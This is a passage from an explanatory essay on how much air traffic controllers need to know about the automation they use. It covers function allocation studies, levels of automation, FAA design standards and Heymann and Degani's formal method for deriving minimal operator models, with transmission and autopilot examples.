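# What air traffic controllers need to know about the automation they work with

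## The controller's work, its automation and three kinds of knowledge

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and keeps traffic moving. Air traffic controllers (ATCOs in some documents) work in airport towers, in approach units, which handle arrivals and departures around busy airports, and in en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, mostly while they are cruising. Each controller or small team is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector.

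Automation of this work began in the 1950s with the exchange of data such as flight plans, and computers took on more tasks from the 1970s, according to SKYbrary's *Automation and ATM* (2025), an entry in an online reference on aviation safety. Software now tracks aircraft, warns of conflicts between them, puts arrivals in order and increasingly proposes instructions. Controllers clearly need to understand the traffic, but it is much less settled how much they need to understand about the software. The answer depends on what the job consists of and which parts of it machines perform.

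### A few minutes in an en route sector

Suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet on routes that cross at a right angle. Both fly at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 64 miles from the crossing point and the other is 66. If nobody intervenes, they will pass about a mile and a half apart in a little over eight minutes. Aircraft in en route airspace must typically be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, a requirement called separation. These two will lose separation after about 7 minutes 40 seconds. Controllers call a predicted loss of separation a conflict.

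On a basic radar display the two aircraft are symbols with a few characters of text beside them, and nothing marks them as a pair. The controller has to notice that they share an altitude, extend both paths mentally and see that the paths meet. The controller could then turn one aircraft, slow it down or have it descend to 34,000 feet. The right choice depends on the surrounding traffic, since another aircraft may already be at 34,000 feet. The controller gives the instruction by radio, listens while the pilot reads it back, and checks the altitude readout a minute later to make sure that the aircraft is descending. The controller does this work for many aircraft at once, and hands each one over to the next sector's controller as it nears the edge of the sector.

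*Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997), a study of human factors in American air traffic control, divides the controller's work into five mental stages: attending to the right source of information, perceiving what is there, building awareness of the situation, planning and deciding, and acting. Controllers skip stages when they immediately know the answer from experience, and they return to earlier stages because what they already understand guides where they look next. They call their awareness of the situation "the picture". It covers where every aircraft is and where it will be shortly. The picture is three-dimensional, although the radar display is flat and shows altitude only as a number.

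Much of a controller's work depends on memory. Controllers use what they have learned over years about procedures, local geography and aircraft performance. They also have to remember to do things later, such as checking that a descending aircraft has reached its new level. Controllers who still record each flight on a paper strip may tilt a strip sideways on the board to remind themselves of an unfinished task.

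The panel also noted that controllers, like other experts, very easily perceive what they expect but are rather bad at perceiving what they don't. If a pilot reads back the wrong altitude, the controller can fix the problem in seconds, but only after hearing the mistake. To catch such mistakes, the controller must listen continuously to messages that are nearly always correct. Much of the software in a control centre exists to help with this kind of monitoring.

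### What the software takes in and puts out

The chapter on automation in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* defines it as a device or system that performs, wholly or partly, a function that a person used to perform. As a result, people stop thinking of a machine as automation once it has done the whole of a job for long enough. Hardly anyone thinks of a car's electric starter as automation, though it replaced a person with a crank.

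The same thing has happened on the radar display. Raw position data jitter, and controllers once had to smooth an aircraft's ragged path by eye. Computers now do that before the controller sees anything. A controller asked to list the automated functions in the room might well leave it out. The main functions are these:

| Function | Takes in | Puts out | Leaves to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
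| Tracking | Radar returns, identity and altitude signals from the aircraft, flight plans | A smoothed, labelled position for each aircraft | Making sense of the picture |
| Conflict alert | Current positions, speeds and altitudes | A warning that two aircraft are about to lose separation | Finding and giving a remedy |
| Conflict prediction | Current tracks and planned routes | Pairs of aircraft likely to conflict further ahead | Judging whether and when to act |
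| Arrival sequencing | Predicted paths of aircraft bound for an airport | A landing order and the expected gaps | The turns and speed changes that produce it |
| Advisories | A predicted conflict or a landing order, with the surrounding traffic | A proposed instruction to an aircraft | Accepting or rejecting it |
| Automated handoff | An aircraft's position and the sector boundary | Transfer to the next sector without a spoken exchange between controllers | Any contact the pilot still needs |

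Conflict alert, which Europeans call short-term conflict alert or STCA, is deliberately limited to drawing attention to a pair of aircraft, and offers no solution. (TCAS, the collision avoidance system in the cockpit, does tell the pilot to climb or descend.) Designers of conflict alert face a trade-off, because warning earlier means warning more often about aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. False alarms annoy controllers, particularly when they had seen the conflict and were about to deal with it. Even so, the National Research Council panel found that controllers generally liked these warnings and had voiced concern when equipment failures made them unavailable.

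Even a modest automated function can change what a controller needs to know. When aircraft are close together on the display, their text labels overlap, so software moves the labels apart. A controller who has learned to judge the relative positions of two aircraft from their labels will then misjudge them. The panel raised a similar concern about data link, which sends text instead of speech between the ground and the cockpit. It can carry information between an automated system and the pilot without the controller knowing.

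### Function allocation in 1951 and 1974

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which parts of the work a person does and which a machine does. The best-known early attempt to do this systematically concerned air traffic control. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University led a group of ten psychologists who advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the design of a future system. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) concluded that people surpassed the machines of the day in six abilities, including detection, perception, improvisation and inductive reasoning. They judged machines better at speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing several things at once.

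Engineers still use versions of this comparison, usually called the Fitts list. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reports the standard complaint that a list of who is better at what encourages engineers to look for places to substitute a machine for a person. The list offers little guidance on how the two will work together afterwards.

Fitts and his colleagues had seen part of that problem and urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. They suggested that engineers seriously consider having machines monitor people instead and prevent dangerous mistakes. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected disagreement on this point and wanted experiments to settle it. Conflict alert, which came into service in later decades, is close to what Fitts and his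 colleagues suggested, since it checks for conflicts that the controller may have missed. More ambitious automation puts the controller back in the monitoring role that worried them.

Two decades later, the US Department of Transportation funded a far more detailed attempt. *Automation Applications in an Advanced Air Traffic Management System* (Mertes and Jenney, 1974) reported a study that the contractor TRW and its partners had largely completed in 1973. The team divided air traffic management into 17 functions, then 60 subfunctions and finally 265 tasks, each small enough to assign entirely to a person or a machine.

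To allocate the tasks, the team had raters score how machine-like each one was, rather than whether it ought to be automated. Raters scored each task on whichever of six capabilities it required: monitoring, sensing, processing information, interpreting it, deciding, and storing and retrieving. For each capability, the score measured how closely the task matched a description of what machines do well, such as watching continuously for rare events. Of 32 raters, from fields such as systems engineering, human factors and air traffic control, 27 finished. Their combined scores ranked the tasks from most machine-like to most human-like. Mertes and Jenney could then divide the ranking into five levels of automation, from help with calculation, through help with decisions, to a system in which people supervised machines and the machines controlled the aircraft.

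The raters agreed well, with a reliability coefficient of 0.82; the team would have accepted 0.60. Surprisingly, they rated following flights, checking them against their plans and keeping them apart as more machine-like than giving pilots information, though most people would regard the first three as the core of the controller's job. The team recommended that machines perform 179 of the final 256 tasks and that people perform the other 77, including every task in an emergency.

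The team then worked out how many people such a system would need, and found that automation creates work as well as removing it. Someone has to read a display whenever information passes from a machine to a person, and enter data whenever it passes back. The team called these induced tasks, and also counted talking to colleagues at other positions as one. At the recommended level of automation, induced tasks would take up 60 percent of all the operators' work. The share would be 83 percent for the operators who watched over flights and kept them apart, whose job was the closest to that of today's controller. Reading displays alone would account for 32 of those 83 percentage points.

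These calculations describe a system that existed only on paper, so the exact percentages are not reliable, but they indicate where the work goes when machines take over tasks. The team counted the seconds it takes to read a display, but not the time it takes to learn enough about the machine to understand what the display shows.

### Levels and stages of automation

"Automated" is too coarse a word for most of these functions. The usual refinement is a ten-level scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the sequel to the 1997 study, uses it in roughly this form:

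1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It cuts the options down to a few.
4. It proposes one.
5. It carries out its proposal if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only when its own program calls for that.
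10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

From level 7 upward, the computer always acts, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out. Choosing among these levels therefore largely means deciding how much the person will know.

A single number still leaves out too much, because a machine may do a great deal at one point in the work and nothing at another. The National Research Council panel therefore separated gathering information from choosing an action, and both of these from carrying it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) set out the version of this idea that most later work uses. It has four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and each can have its own level of automation.

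Tracking belongs to the first stage and conflict alert mainly to the second. Conflict alert does a lot of analysis but goes no further, so it is at level 1 at the deciding stage. A system of advisories reaches level 4 or 5 there. Automated handoff extends to the action itself. The 1998 panel considered that acceptable because a handoff has predictable consequences and little risk. It was warier of a computer that sends instructions to aircraft, since a pilot may be unable to comply or may follow them wrongly, and it wanted lower levels of automation where the outcome is that uncertain.

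Such scales provide a vocabulary for describing which part of a function the machine performs and how far it goes before a person has to act. Cummings notes that critics find them too concerned with who has authority and too little with cooperation, and that the levels were never meant as strict design rules. Parasuraman and colleagues also insist that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, which fits the induced tasks of the 1974 study. One such change is that the controller now has to understand the machine.

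### What there is to know about a conflict alert

Psychologists call a person's internal picture of a system a mental model. People use it to explain what the system does and to predict what it will do next. A controller has a mental model of the traffic and another, usually much sketchier, of the software. The corresponding term for the machine is knowledge base. The term comes from expert systems, which are programs that reason from stored facts and rules, and it originally meant those facts and rules. More broadly, it can cover the inner content of any automated system, including the numerical weights that a neural network has learned from data. The question of how much controllers need to know then becomes how much of the software's knowledge base, if any, their mental model of the software should reflect.

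A simple, imaginary conflict alert helps to distinguish the kinds of knowledge. Every few seconds it uses each aircraft's position, speed, direction and rate of climb to project its path in a straight line two minutes ahead. If two paths come too close, it warns the controller. For the pair of airliners at 35,000 feet, the warning would come after about 5 minutes 40 seconds if the controller had done nothing by then.

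Knowledge of allocation means knowing which functions are automated and which of those are currently working. For the alert, the controller knows that software is checking the aircraft in the sector for conflicts, that people must still find the remedy, and that the alert is switched on. The last item is easy to overlook because the display may look the same when technicians have turned the alert off for maintenance as when there are no conflicts. A controller who doesn't know about the maintenance will assume there are no conflicts. Such gaps in knowledge have contributed to accidents.

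Knowledge of behaviour means knowing what the automation does with given inputs and where it stops being reliable. Suppose an aircraft is climbing through 33,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, with an instruction to level off at 34,000, and another is crossing above it at 35,000. The imaginary alert has no record of the instruction, so it projects the climb past 34,000 feet and sounds, although the pilot is about to level off. A controller who knows the alert's behaviour expects this warning. The controller also expects very little notice if an aircraft turns suddenly, because the alert assumes before the turn that the aircraft will continue in a straight line.

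Knowledge of inner workings means knowing the rules, algorithm, data or learned weights that produce the behaviour. Here it would include the formula that extends the tracks, the method for filtering out errors in the radar data, and the number of successive predictions that must agree before the alarm sounds. It would also include the reasons for the design, such as why the system does not use the altitude at which the pilot is supposed to level off. Using that altitude would have prevented the false alarm, but it might delay the warning if a pilot mishears the instruction and keeps climbing.

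A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A controller with ten years in the same sector may predict the alert's warnings very well without ever having seen the formula. The programmer who wrote the formula cannot tell from it whether the alert is running tonight. Knowing how the automation works plausibly helps someone predict its behaviour in a new situation, which is harder to do from experience, if it follows a short list of rules. This is much less likely to help with a neural network, since a person can have every one of its weights on paper and still be unable to predict what it will do.

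The line between behaviour and inner workings is blurry. For example, "It assumes that aircraft fly straight on" describes both what the alert does and how it does it. A workable test is to count a statement as describing behaviour if the controller could check it by watching traffic and warnings on the display. A controller could check the statement about straight flight this way, but not the details of the radar filter.

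The line between knowledge of allocation and the other two kinds is firmer, because part of that knowledge goes out of date from minute to minute. The National Research Council panel's account of the controller's mind makes a similar distinction. It places the characteristics and capabilities of equipment in long-term memory, alongside geography and aircraft performance. It places awareness of automated equipment's current mode in the picture of the situation, which the controller has to keep refreshing. Training can teach controllers about the equipment's characteristics and capabilities, but they depend on displays and on being told for its current mode.

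Researchers and designers have proposed four answers to how much of this knowledge a controller needs. The first is that controllers should know what is automated but can leave how it works to the engineers. The second is that they should also know how it works, so that they can recognise when it will go wrong. The third is to have the software display the reasons for its actions in terms of traffic, which controllers already understand. The fourth is to divide the work differently, for instance by having the machine handle whole flights, so that controllers need to know less.

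## The case for knowing what is automated but not how it works

On this view, controllers need to know which functions the software performs, whether it is performing them now, where it stops being reliable, and whether they or the software has the final say. They can leave its formulas, rules and data to the engineers.

Consider what a controller can do with a warning or an advisory. The controller can act on it, look for a better remedy or dismiss it. Now suppose that engineers replace the program overnight with one that uses entirely different mathematics but produces the same output at the same times and fails in the same circumstances. Nothing that the controller does the next morning should change. If the engineers instead keep the mathematics and cut the warning time from eight minutes to four, the controller has to work differently, and needs to hear about it before the shift starts.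 Knowledge of the mathematics is useful in the sector only if it helps the controller anticipate the output, and there may be quicker ways to teach that. (Researchers have since turned this idea into a method for calculating the least that an operator must know.)

One practical argument is that controllers have very little time, and another is that the contents of the software change. Both came up when engineers first considered artificial intelligence for air traffic control.

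### The 1985 workshop

In October 1985, invited specialists spent a day at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington discussing how AI might fit into air traffic control. The organisers believed it was the first formal meeting on the subject, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986). Most of the discussion concerned expert systems.

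Antonio Elias and John Pararas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a session with MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics when doctors had to start treatment before a laboratory could identify the bacteria. In that session, MYCIN asked the doctor 48 questions about the patient. A controller with two minutes' warning of a conflict would have to answer that many questions at one every two and a half seconds, which would leave no time to instruct the pilot.

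Robinson's *Preliminary Report* and a final report that followed it give the conclusions of one of the workshop's two discussion groups. The group thought the limited time for "discussion" between person and machine was a severe problem in air traffic control. It wanted people to be able to take over the machine's functions quickly, and engineers to update the system's expertise rapidly from operational experience. It thought the system might soon go beyond the experience of the experts who had supplied its rules. A controller who had memorised those rules in training would soon have been relying on an old version.

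The size of the knowledge base is a weaker reason for controllers not to learn how the automation works, at least for the expert systems of that period. Robert Brown of NASA's Johnson Space Center described NAVEX, which monitored estimates of the space shuttle's position and velocity. The experts who did this work guessed that they used between one thousand and several thousand rules, but Brown's team needed only 110. A determined controller could learn 110 rules, though it would still be hard to work out which rules combined to produce a particular answer while two aircraft were converging.

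NAVEX also provides an apparent counterexample to this view. The people at the console needed two or more years of training and had to know how a Kalman filter works, which is the mathematical procedure that combines noisy radar measurements into a running estimate of position and velocity. But their job was to decide when to exclude a radar station's data and when to restart or stop the filter. An air traffic controller only uses the smoothed tracks that a comparable program produces, and leaves such decisions to technicians. What people need to know about a machine depends on what they can do to it, so some people may need long training to work with a filter that others can use with almost none.

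At the workshop, Brown warned that expert systems normally fail abruptly, and that near the edge of what their rules cover they start giving "very, very idiotic answers". Robinson reported that users should understand the system's domain, meaning the range of problems it can handle, and stop relying on it near the boundary. This is difficult if the idiotic answers look like all the others on the display. As a simple safeguard, MYCIN ended the session if the doctor typed "no" to its fourth question, which established whether there was an infection at all. A similar check in air traffic control would work only if the designers had identified the boundary and the software had the data to detect it.

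### AERA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already planning to automate much more of the controller's work. Paul Neumann of the FAA told the workshop about Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), which was to be introduced in three phases.

In AERA 1, software would project each aircraft's position along its planned route and warn of conflicts about 20 minutes ahead. It would also warn when an aircraft was heading into restricted airspace or a sector was about to become too busy. Ten working controllers spent about 12 weeks reviewing these plans and recommended six more functions, including an aid that would offer up to four solutions when a controller asked for help. AERA 2 would work out solutions automatically, subject to the controller's approval. AERA 3 would send clearances, which are authorisations to fly a particular route or altitude, to pilots without the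 controller's involvement. The FAA had barely defined AERA 3 in 1985 and never brought it into service.

The most important things for a controller to know would have changed from phase to phase. While the software only detected problems, the controller would need to know which problems it looked for and how far ahead, because people still did everything else. Once it offered solutions, the controller would also need to know what counted as a solution. Neumann explained that the aid in AERA 1 would have a limited number of strategies and would notify the controller if it found no solution. He added that a solution might remove a conflict but cause a problem with the flow of traffic later. Both facts affect what the controller does next, and the controller can understand them without knowing how the program searches.

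With AERA 3, a controller who stepped in would need to know at once which aircraft the software had instructed and what the instructions were. The controller would also need the skills to do the work, and knowing the software's rules would not restore those skills if they had been lost. Michael Kaul of the BDM Corporation, who was presenting an AI assistant for fighter pilots, observed that a thunderstorm can require every skill a controller has, and that people who stop practising lose their skills.

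### What the FAA asks of its own systems

The FAA later wrote much of this into the *Human Factors Design Standard*, which applies to equipment it develops and buys. Ahlstrom and Longo (2003) compiled the first edition. The standard's chapter *Automation* draws heavily on Charles Billings, who set out principles of human-centred automation at NASA. As the FAA applies these principles, the person must remain in command, so they must be able to monitor the automation, predict its behaviour and know what it is meant to accomplish.

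Ahlstrom (2016), in *Human Factors Design Standard*, kept these clauses almost unchanged. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, then drafted a replacement for the chapter at the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation. In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The clauses that bear most directly on what users know are these:

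| What the user gets | 2003 edition | 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the automation's operating mode, intent, function and output | Should | No separate clause, but the same four items define "mode awareness" |
| Continuous awareness of whether each automated system is working | Should | Should |
| Clarity about whether the person or the computer performs a task at a given time | Should | Should |
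| Command over the automation | Shall | No separate clause, but users should be able to delegate functions and take them back |
| Predictable behaviour | Shall | Should |
| Notice of failure or degradation | Shall | Shall |
| A warning when a problem is beyond a decision aid's capability | Should | Should |
| An adequate mental model of how the system works | Should | No such clause |
| Training to understand fully how the automation functions | Should | Set aside for future guidance on training |
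| Access to the rules or algorithms that a decision aid uses | Should | Users should be aware of the information and rules behind proposed solutions |

A mode is a state that determines how the automation responds to a given situation. For example, a tool might only propose instructions in one mode but send them to aircraft in another.

The clauses on function, failure, authority and capability fit the view closely. The FAA also gives a good reason for wanting automation to behave predictably. Users who know what to expect when it is working can more easily notice a failure. Another clause recommends that a system with no incidents for a long time should indicate that it is still monitoring. A controller who sees no conflict alerts could then tell whether the sector is quiet or technicians have switched the alert function off.

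The recommendation of an "adequate understanding (mental model)" is harder to reconcile with this view. The FAA defines a mental model as a person's understanding of the processes underlying a system's operation, so an adequate understanding must include more than knowing what to expect. The FAA says users need such a model to monitor the system, predict its future states and diagnose its failures. Yet in the same chapter, it tells designers of decision aids to present no more information than the immediate task requires.

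These clauses are compatible if controllers learn how the software works in training and see only the essentials at the console. They are also easier to reconcile because the standard covers equipment for technicians as well as controllers, and diagnosing a failure is mostly a technician's job. But controllers have to predict what the automation will do, and the FAA clearly thought in 2003 that some knowledge of how it works would help them.

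Cardosi and colleagues left the clause on mental models out of their draft. When they explain predictability, they use "mental model" for the expectations that users form through training, procedures and experience, which is much closer to knowledge of how the automation behaves. They also reproduce guidelines by Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, one of which advises designers to minimise operators' need to understand the underlying software. However, the draft does not clearly endorse hiding how automation works, because it also recommends that automated systems make clear why they are doing something and that decision aids give a rationale for their recommendations. The draft has not replaced the 2016 edition by Ahlstrom, which the FAA still gives as the reference.

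### A conflict advisory tool, function by function

For example, a tool might predict conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and propose a remedy, which it sends to the aircraft by data link once the controller approves.

| Function | Who performs it | When that changes | What the controller must know | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking aircraft | Software | A radar fails and the software switches to backup data | Which positions are less accurate than usual | How the software filters radar data |
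| Predicting conflicts | Software | Technicians switch the tool off, or an aircraft leaves its planned route | Whether the tool is on, how far ahead it looks and which aircraft it no longer covers | The equations for the predicted paths |
| Proposing a remedy | Software | The software finds no remedy | That the controller must now find one, and that the tool takes no account of storms or of spoken instructions that nobody has entered | The order in which the program tries remedies, and how it weighs fuel against delay |
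| Approving the remedy | Controller | Never | That nothing goes to an aircraft without approval, and when a proposal expires | How the software records the decision |
| Sending the instruction | Software, or the controller by radio if the aircraft has no data link | The link fails or the pilot does not reply | Whether the pilot has received and accepted the instruction | How the software encodes the message |
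| Checking that the aircraft complies | Software and controller | The controller changes the instruction by radio | That the tool uses the old instruction until someone enters the new one | How the software tells a real deviation from radar error |

Suppose two airliners are converging at 35,000 feet, about eight minutes from the crossing point, and the tool proposes that one of them descend to 34,000 feet. A minute earlier, the controller told a third aircraft by radio to climb from 33,000 to 34,000 feet, but has not yet entered the instruction. The tool has no record of the climb, so it finds no conflict with its proposal. A controller who knows that the tool uses only the instructions entered in the system will reject the proposal. Knowing how the tool ranks descents against turns would not have revealed the danger.

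Suppose instead that the proposal is sound and the controller approves it, but the data link fails. The controller has to learn that the message did not arrive and call the pilot. If the display explained the descent very well but did not show that the link had failed, both airliners would still be heading for a loss of separation.

The last column of the table contains only details of the software. Under this view, designers should still let controllers see the traffic. The FAA cites Daniel Garland and V. David Hopkin, who wrote about controllers' awareness of traffic, for the warning that people may process less information, or process it less deeply, once a machine takes over some of their tasks. They may then understand the overall situation less well. The FAA therefore recommends that users be able to see, or at least call up, the data behind any information a decision aid has processed.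 In this example, the controller should be able to check the positions, altitudes and routes of all three aircraft, whatever the tool proposes.

### Stating the limits

The main objection is that nobody can say where a tool stops being reliable without giving some account of how it works. Cardosi and colleagues come close to this objection when they recommend that users know what information a decision aid uses and the rules by which it selects and prioritises solutions. They point out that the aid may lack information that a person would consider, such as the weather. Users who don't realise this may trust the aid too much, or may think it is malfunctioning when it is working as designed. The FAA had noted in 2003 that users need to know how an aid does its task to decide whether to use it in an unfamiliar situation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers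 also tend to leave unfamiliar situations to people.

Defenders of the view can reply that engineers should translate the limits into conditions controllers can observe. A controller can follow the instruction "Do not rely on proposed turns near a storm" without being told how the program works, provided the display shows storms. The software can report some limits itself, as the AERA aid would have done when it found no solution. Training can cover others, and the FAA recommends teaching users to recognise the conditions in which automation performs well or badly. All of this counts as knowledge of how the automation behaves.

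How well this works depends on how long the list of conditions is. For the imaginary straight-line conflict alert, the list would include aircraft that are about to turn or level off, are in a holding pattern or are changing speed. A controller would learn this more easily from one sentence saying that the alert assumes each aircraft will keep moving as it is now. That sentence also covers cases the list leaves out. It describes behaviour as well as mechanism, so a defender of the view can include it in the training, and in a case like this the two sides would teach controllers nearly the same thing.

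They disagree more seriously about unforeseen failures. Engineers can list only the failure conditions they have worked out or come across in testing and service, and software cannot warn of a limit it cannot detect. A controller who has learned only the list gets no warning of anything missing from it. One who understands a simple mechanism might see the failure coming, given time to think. If the software uses hundreds of interacting rules or a neural network, either controller would probably have to catch the failure by noticing that the proposal made no sense for the traffic.

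## How to work out the least an operator must know

If two programs give a controller the same outputs and fail in the same circumstances, the controller can treat them as one program. Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, applied the same idea to the internal states of a single machine. In papers published mainly between 2000 and 2007, they showed how to work out which states an operator must tell apart and which a manual and a display can safely combine. Their main examples are a vehicle's transmission and an airliner's autopilot, but the method applies to any machine an engineer can describe as a list of states.

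### Machine, task, interface and user model

Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* describes a machine by its states and the events that move it from one state to another. The user triggers some events, by pressing a button, for example, while others happen automatically. The whole machine can be drawn as a diagram, with boxes for the states and labelled arrows for the events.

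The task divides the machine's states into groups, which Heymann and Degani call specification classes. The user must always know which class the machine is in and which class it is about to enter. The task itself gives no reason to tell apart two states in the same class, but the user may still need to if the same action leads from them to different classes. The method is designed to find such cases.

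The interface can show the user each event individually, use one signal for several events, or hide an event completely. The user model, also drawn as boxes and arrows, is the simplified machine that manuals and training describe. It is the mental model that someone would have after learning the manual perfectly.

Heymann and Degani want the interface and user model to be correct, so that the user can perform the task without ever being misled. They also want them to be succinct, with as few states and events as possible. If the machine is deterministic, meaning that each event has only one possible result in each state, engineers can achieve correctness simply by giving the user the complete diagram. But nobody could keep track of a complete diagram of a real autopilot.

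To check a proposed user model, an engineer runs it alongside the machine on paper, and lists every combination of machine state and user-model state that can arise. In an article in the journal *Human Factors* in 2007, Heymann and Degani distinguished three faults that can turn up in that list:

- In an **error state**, the interface indicates one class while the machine is in another. A display might show that a conflict alert is fully working when only its sound is.
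- In a **restricting state**, the machine can make a change that the user model leaves out. Technicians might be able to switch the alert off in a way that the controllers' manual never mentions.
- In an **augmenting state**, the user model includes a change that the machine cannot make. The manual might describe a button for restoring the visual warning that does nothing during maintenance.

### The vehicle transmission

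Heymann and Degani's worked example is a simplified transmission. The driver uses a lever to select one of three speeds (low, medium or high), and the transmission shifts automatically between finer settings within each speed. It has eight states: L1, L2 and L3 in low, M1 and M2 in medium, and H1, H2 and H3 in high. The driver must know the current speed and the next one, so the three speeds are the specification classes.

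In low, pushing the lever up from L1 or L2 selects medium, but pushing it up from L3 selects high. If the manual and the dashboard mention only low, medium and high, the driver can predict what the lever will do in medium and high, but not whether pushing it up from low will select medium or high.

An obvious repair, dividing low into two parts and having the dashboard signal each automatic shift, also fails. The manual would state that an automatic upshift takes the transmission from the first part, where the lever leads to medium, to the second, where it leads to high. But the transmission starts in L1, and one automatic upshift takes it only to L2, where the lever still selects medium. A driver who trusts the manual would expect high. The check finds this error state after two events.

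Heymann and Degani's procedure avoids this kind of guesswork by starting from the complete machine and merging as many states as possible:

1. List every pair of states. Mark a pair as incompatible if its two states belong to different specification classes.
2. Take each remaining pair and follow every event that can happen in both states. If an event leads to two states that are already marked as incompatible, mark the original pair as incompatible as well. An event that leads both states to the same place is no reason to keep them apart.
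3. Repeat the second step until a full pass produces no new marks. The user model can merge any pair that is still unmarked.
4. Form the largest possible groups in which every pair is unmarked. Then choose a set of these groups that includes every state and contains no group it could do without. Heymann and Degani call this a minimal cover.
5. Turn each chosen group into one state of the user model, and draw the arrows between groups that the machine's own arrows require.
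6. Simplify the events. The interface can hide an event that never moves the user model to a different state, and can use a single signal for events that always have the same effects as each other.

Two states in the same class are compatible if every event that can occur in both leads either to the same state or to two states that are themselves compatible. Because the definition refers to itself, an incompatibility can spread backwards through the machine, one event at a time.

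The transmission's eight states make 28 pairs. The first step marks 21 of them, because their states belong to different speeds. The other seven are these:

| Pair | What the events show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L3 | Lever up leads to medium from L1 and to high from L3 | Keep apart |
| L2 and L3 | Lever up leads to medium from L2 and to high from L3 | Keep apart |
| L1 and L2 | Lever up leads to M1 from both, but an automatic upshift leads to L2 and L3, which are incompatible | Keep apart |
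| M1 and M2 | No event leads to an incompatible pair | Merge |
| H1 and H2, H1 and H3, H2 and H3 | No event leads to an incompatible pair | Merge |

The obvious repair failed because of the pair L1 and L2. Both states respond the same way to the lever, so a designer who considered only the next action would merge them. They differ only after an automatic upshift followed by a push of the lever.

The finished user model has five states: L1, L2, L3, medium and high. The driver can ignore the finer settings in medium and high but has to keep track of every automatic shift in low, and the interface cannot hide or combine any events. Heymann and Degani also reduce a more abstract machine from nine states and 25 arrows to five states and 16 arrows. In that machine, they can hide one event and give two others a shared signal.

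Oddly, some states in the nine-state machine belong to two groups at once. Heymann and Degani concede that models produced this way are not necessarily intuitive or easy to relate to the underlying machine. Some machines also have several minimal covers, all correct, so a designer has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which is easiest to display.

### An altitude that no display showed

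Degani and Heymann had already found a more serious ambiguity in the autopilot of a modern airliner, which they studied in a flight simulator. Their paper *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* explains it with an aircraft climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet. In this example, the autopilot automatically enters a mode called capture at 7,000 feet and gradually levels the aircraft off. The altitude at which capture starts varies with factors such as the rate of climb.

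An aircraft is climbing through 8,500 feet when a controller tells the pilot to descend, and the pilot dials in the new altitude. If the new altitude is above 7,000 feet, where capture started, the aircraft descends to it and levels off, as it would for 8,000 feet. If the new altitude is below 7,000 feet, such as 6,000 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely despite the new setting. No display shows the altitude where capture started, at the time or afterwards.

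The manufacturer's training manual did not mention this condition. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) compares the manual with the autopilot's actual behaviour. According to the manual, selecting any altitude below a climbing aircraft would cancel the levelling off. This is true of 6,000 feet in the example but false of 8,000. Combining the manual's model with the machine's showed that the same pilot action in capture mode led to two different outcomes that the pilot could not tell apart.

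Correcting the manual would not be enough, because the pilot would know the rule but not the altitude needed to apply it. To get that altitude, the pilot would have to notice the automatic mode change, read the altimeter at that moment and remember the reading. Degani and Heymann conclude that the interface must show either the altitude or whether the aircraft will level off. Showing whether it will level off looks better, because the pilot would not have to make a comparison at a busy moment. The pilot would also not need to know the hidden altitude or the equation that determines it, as long as the display distinguishes the two outcomes.

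Several pilots had reported trouble with this function to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports. In the case Degani and Heymann quote, an airliner was passing 26,500 feet on its way to 27,000 when a controller cleared it to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000 feet, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet.

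The incident shows how serious this behaviour can be, but it is weaker evidence that the hidden altitude confused the crew. They had selected an altitude well below the aircraft, and even the faulty manual implied that the aircraft would then keep climbing. They may not have known that rule, or they may have missed such a gentle climb. The formal analysis is more persuasive because it shows that even an attentive pilot who had learned the manual perfectly would sometimes make the wrong prediction.

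### A conflict alert under maintenance

An invented conflict alert shows how the method could be used in a control room. The alert normally gives both a flashing label and a sound, and it switches automatically between radar A and radar B. Technicians ask the controller for permission before starting maintenance on it. The controller must know which warnings are working now and, before agreeing, which will still work during the maintenance. The specification classes are therefore full alert, sound only and no alert.

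In the first design, the effect of maintenance depends on the radar in use. If the alert is using radar A, maintenance leaves the sound only. If it is using radar B, maintenance leaves no alert at all. When the work ends, the alert goes back to the radar it was using before. In the second design, maintenance leaves the sound in both cases, and the alert always restarts on radar A. The merging table for the two designs is:

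| Pair of states | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Normal on A, normal on B | Same class, but maintenance leads to sound only from A and no alert from B: keep apart | Same class, and maintenance leads to sound only from both: merge |
| Normal on A, sound only | Different classes: keep apart | Different classes: keep apart |
| Normal on B, sound only | Different classes: keep apart | Different classes: keep apart |
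| Normal on A, no alert | Different classes: keep apart | No such pair |
| Normal on B, no alert | Different classes: keep apart | No such pair |
| Sound only, no alert | Different classes: keep apart | No such pair |

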